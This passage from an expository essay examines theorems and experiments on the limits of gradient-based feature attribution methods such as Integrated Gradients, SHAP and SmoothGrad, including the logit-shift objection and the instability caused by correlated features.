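A defender of completeness can reply that the attributions in the table correctly describe the change in output from the baseline to the input. For the middle function, the output rises by 1, and the only feature accounts for all of that rise. Whether the output would rise further is a question about influence, but users also rely on attributions to answer it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that this inference needs further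 assumptions about the model.

The theorem is also about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues add a result about averages. They take the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baselines lies between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. The proof omits a term, the average of the baselines, so it works only if that average is zero. With n = 2 and two equally likely baselines, −0.8 and 0.8, the signs disagree for 31% of the functions. A single baseline of 0.8 also meets the stated condition, but the signs then disagree for only 2%.

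### Experiments with trained networks

To test whether trained networks are better behaved than the functions in a proof, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were sets of small images, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. This gave them the correct answers to two questions: whether increasing the feature leads to a higher average output than decreasing it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to predict the answers by comparing each attribution with a threshold, and they repeated this for 40 thresholds.

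Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did much better than guessing on only some of the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tables are often simple enough for a local slope to be a good guide to larger changes.

The experiment puts Integrated Gradients at an unnecessary disadvantage. For the question about direction, the researchers compared the attribution with the threshold without dividing by the feature's difference from the baseline. One of their two baselines set every feature to zero, which was the average value in the rescaled tables. With this baseline, the function 3x has an attribution of −3 at x = −1, although increasing x raises the output. Their other baseline set every feature to its minimum, so the difference was never negative and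 this sign error could not occur. That may be one reason the zero baseline generally did worse. The black pixels of handwritten digits also count against Integrated Gradients, because pixels that equal the baseline always get an attribution of zero. The theorem doesn't depend on these choices, because it covers every way of using the attributions.

### What a single gradient reveals

Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that, for a small enough distance δ, the plain gradient can always separate models whose output changes by at most δε/2 within that distance from models whose output changes by more than δε. A suitable δ exists for any one function, but it depends on the function, and the proposition fixes one δ for the whole class. For example, if u is the distance from x, the functions 0 and Cu² both have a slope of zero at x, so the gradient cannot separate them. But the second changes by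 Cδ² within the distance δ, which is more than δε if C is large enough.

The claim becomes true if curvature is limited. If no slope changes faster than K per unit of distance, the gradient separates the two groups for every δ up to ε/(2K). The gradient also separates them perfectly if every model in the class is linear within δ of the input. The table above shows such a case, in which Integrated Gradients fails.

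Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion from a different definition. They assume a user who knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its prediction for x. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could still be. Complexity here means how well the functions in the set can fit random labels at randomly drawn points.

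By this definition, the gradient is informative about linear functions, because the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. It isn't informative about differentiable functions in general, because one can alter any candidate in a tiny area around x to give it the required gradient there without changing its values at the other points. The candidates then fit random labels as well as before. The gradient is uninformative even about functions that stay within a tiny distance of a straight line, because a small, rapid ripple can give them any slope at x. Günther and colleagues show that the gradient is informative if the functions have small gradients and low curvature.

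This definition is demanding because it tests whether the slope at one point can be used to infer how the function behaves elsewhere. The gradient at x still correctly describes the effect of very small changes at x. Linear agreement and distributional marginality also do not guarantee anything about inputs outside the distribution of interest.

### Naming the task and querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs the task concerns. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by at least 0.01 when one feature rises by up to 0.05, and we know that the output never changes faster than the feature does. If the output has changed by 0.01 at some point, it must still differ from its original value at every point less than 0.01 away. Five evaluations spaced 0.01 apart will therefore detect the change. Integrated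 Gradients can still fail under the same limit on the rate of change, since none of the functions in the table has a slope steeper than 1.

The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 evaluations at random points detect a change more than 90% of the time. They call the method brute force and leave more efficient methods with similar guarantees to future work.

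For the loan applicant's question, an averaged gradient also gives the exact answer. Bilodeau and colleagues compare the average output when feature j rises by up to δ with the average when it falls by up to δ. If all sizes of change are equally likely, integrating the slope shows that the difference is

$$\delta\int_{-\delta}^{\delta}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x+v\,e_j)\,\frac{\delta-|v|}{\delta^2}\,dv$$

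where e_j stands for a unit step in feature j. The integral is the influence of feature j over a distribution of interest that varies only that feature, peaks at x and falls to zero at a distance of δ. Its sign therefore tells the applicant which direction is better on average. Each feature needs its own distribution, and estimating the average takes many gradients, so this isn't necessarily cheaper than querying the model. But it shows that the theorem is no obstacle to averaged gradients as such. They can answer the question if the user chooses the distribution to fit it.

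### Adding the same function to every logit

Another objection concerns the quantity of interest. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function r(x) to every logit of a classifier. The probabilities stay the same because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c+r)}{\sum_k\exp(S_k+r)}=\frac{\exp(r)\exp S_c}{\exp(r)\sum_k\exp S_k}=P_c$$

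However, the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of r, which can be anything. For example, if r = −S₁, the logit of class 1 is zero for every input, so its Saliency Map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are zero everywhere, even though the classifier's predictions are unchanged.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a larger version of VGG16. Such a change badly distorted heatmaps computed from the logits but did not alter those computed from the probabilities.

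This can matter even when nobody tampers with the network, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't determine the part that all the logits share. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why logit gradients look meaningful at all. They suggest that an ordinary classifier's logits also describe, to some extent, how likely each picture is within its class, and that the gradients show how to make the picture more typical of that class.

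To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and strengthened or weakened this property during training. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how well each network still classified the pictures. The networks with the strengthened property did better. In a second test, gradients from those networks were better than an ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network could do without. Srinivas and Fleuret take this as support for their hypothesis. The second result is also a reason to be wary of testing maps by replacing pixels, because a map computed from one network can't show anything specific to another.

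The difference of two logits is immune to the whole argument:

$$(S_i+r)-(S_j+r)=S_i-S_j$$

The two sides are equal for every input, so their gradients are equal too, and so is any average of those gradients. The logarithm of a probability is also immune, and its gradient is an average of such differences:

$$\nabla\ln P_i=\sum_k P_k\,\nabla(S_i-S_k)$$

The objection therefore applies to the original Saliency Map, which uses a single logit, but not to the softmax scores in the image experiments of Sundararajan and colleagues, or to the comparative quantities that Leino and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against logit gradients in general, but their argument only rules out quantities that change when the same amount is added to every logit. The axioms take the quantity of interest as given, so one can defend them by saying that both maps of a single logit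 are correct, each for its own function, and that the user should have chosen a quantity that the predictions determine.

The shift doesn't change the gradient of the loss either, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that a tiny, rapid ripple like the one discussed earlier can.

### No method fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues treat an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the network, and they prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. The saturating score, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, illustrates the idea. At an input of 2, each method gives a different slope, which we can use to predict how far the score falls when the input decreases.

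| Change in the input | Actual fall | Gradient (slope 0) | SmoothGrad, σ = 1 (slope 0.159) | Average on the line from 0 (slope 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| From 2 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 |

The gradient gives a model's exact rate of response to very small changes in the input, but it does not determine its response to large ones. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, so it accounts for the full change in output between those two points but can be wrong about the effect of small changes near the input.

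Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d, where d is the largest error, over all inputs, of the best simple function available. The explanation is itself one of the simple functions, so its largest error over all inputs is at least d, and any neighbourhood that contains the input with that error satisfies the theorem. For straight lines and the saturating score between 0 and 2, the best choice is 0.25 + 0.5x, which is off by 0.25 at 0, 1 and 2, so d is 0.25.

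The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The bad neighbourhood may be far from the input the user cares about, and the theorem doesn't show that another method would do better there. Bilodeau and colleagues note that in their own theorem, the failure occurs in the region around the input. Han and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of a real trade-off. They took a network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries and altered the features that each method ranked lowest. When they set those features to zero, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were among the best methods. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were best.

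Defenders of an averaged gradient can accept all of this, because influence is still the best least-squares fit to the network's gradients over the distribution the user chooses. Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by whether an explanation recovers the model whenever the model is as simple as the explanation. For linear models this criterion is equivalent to linear agreement, so it favours the gradient and SmoothGrad over Integrated Gradients.

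### Correlated features and retrained models

Caraker and colleagues claim that no ranking of features can be "faithful, stable, and complete" if some of the features are strongly correlated. Their claim is about a set of models trained with different random seeds, and they assume that some of these models are equally good but rank two correlated features in opposite orders. "Stable" means that the ranking is the same for all of these models, and "complete" means that it ranks every pair of features, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom. The rankings are also global, for example by the average size of each feature's SHAP values over a dataset.

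Given these definitions, the core of the proof is short. A fixed ranking that puts income above debt is wrong for the models that rely more on debt, and the reverse ranking is wrong for the others. Only a tie avoids both errors, but allowing ties gives up completeness as defined above.

The assumption is plausible when two features carry nearly the same information, as with the two thermometers in the discussion of baselines, but less so when one feature predicts the answer clearly better. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They checked their proofs by computer, which rules out errors of logic but can't show that the assumptions hold for a given dataset. Their more detailed formulas need further assumptions about each type of model. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, they derive that the favoured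 feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. At ρ = 0.8 this is about 2.8. For neural networks, the factor depends on the random starting weights.

These results don't count against an attribution method applied to a single network, and Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP is correct for each model. If one network relies on income and a retrained copy relies on debt, a faithful method should give different results for the two. A rejected applicant needs the explanation for the model that made the decision, but a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the population can't learn that from one network. For that purpose, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the differences are too small to trust.
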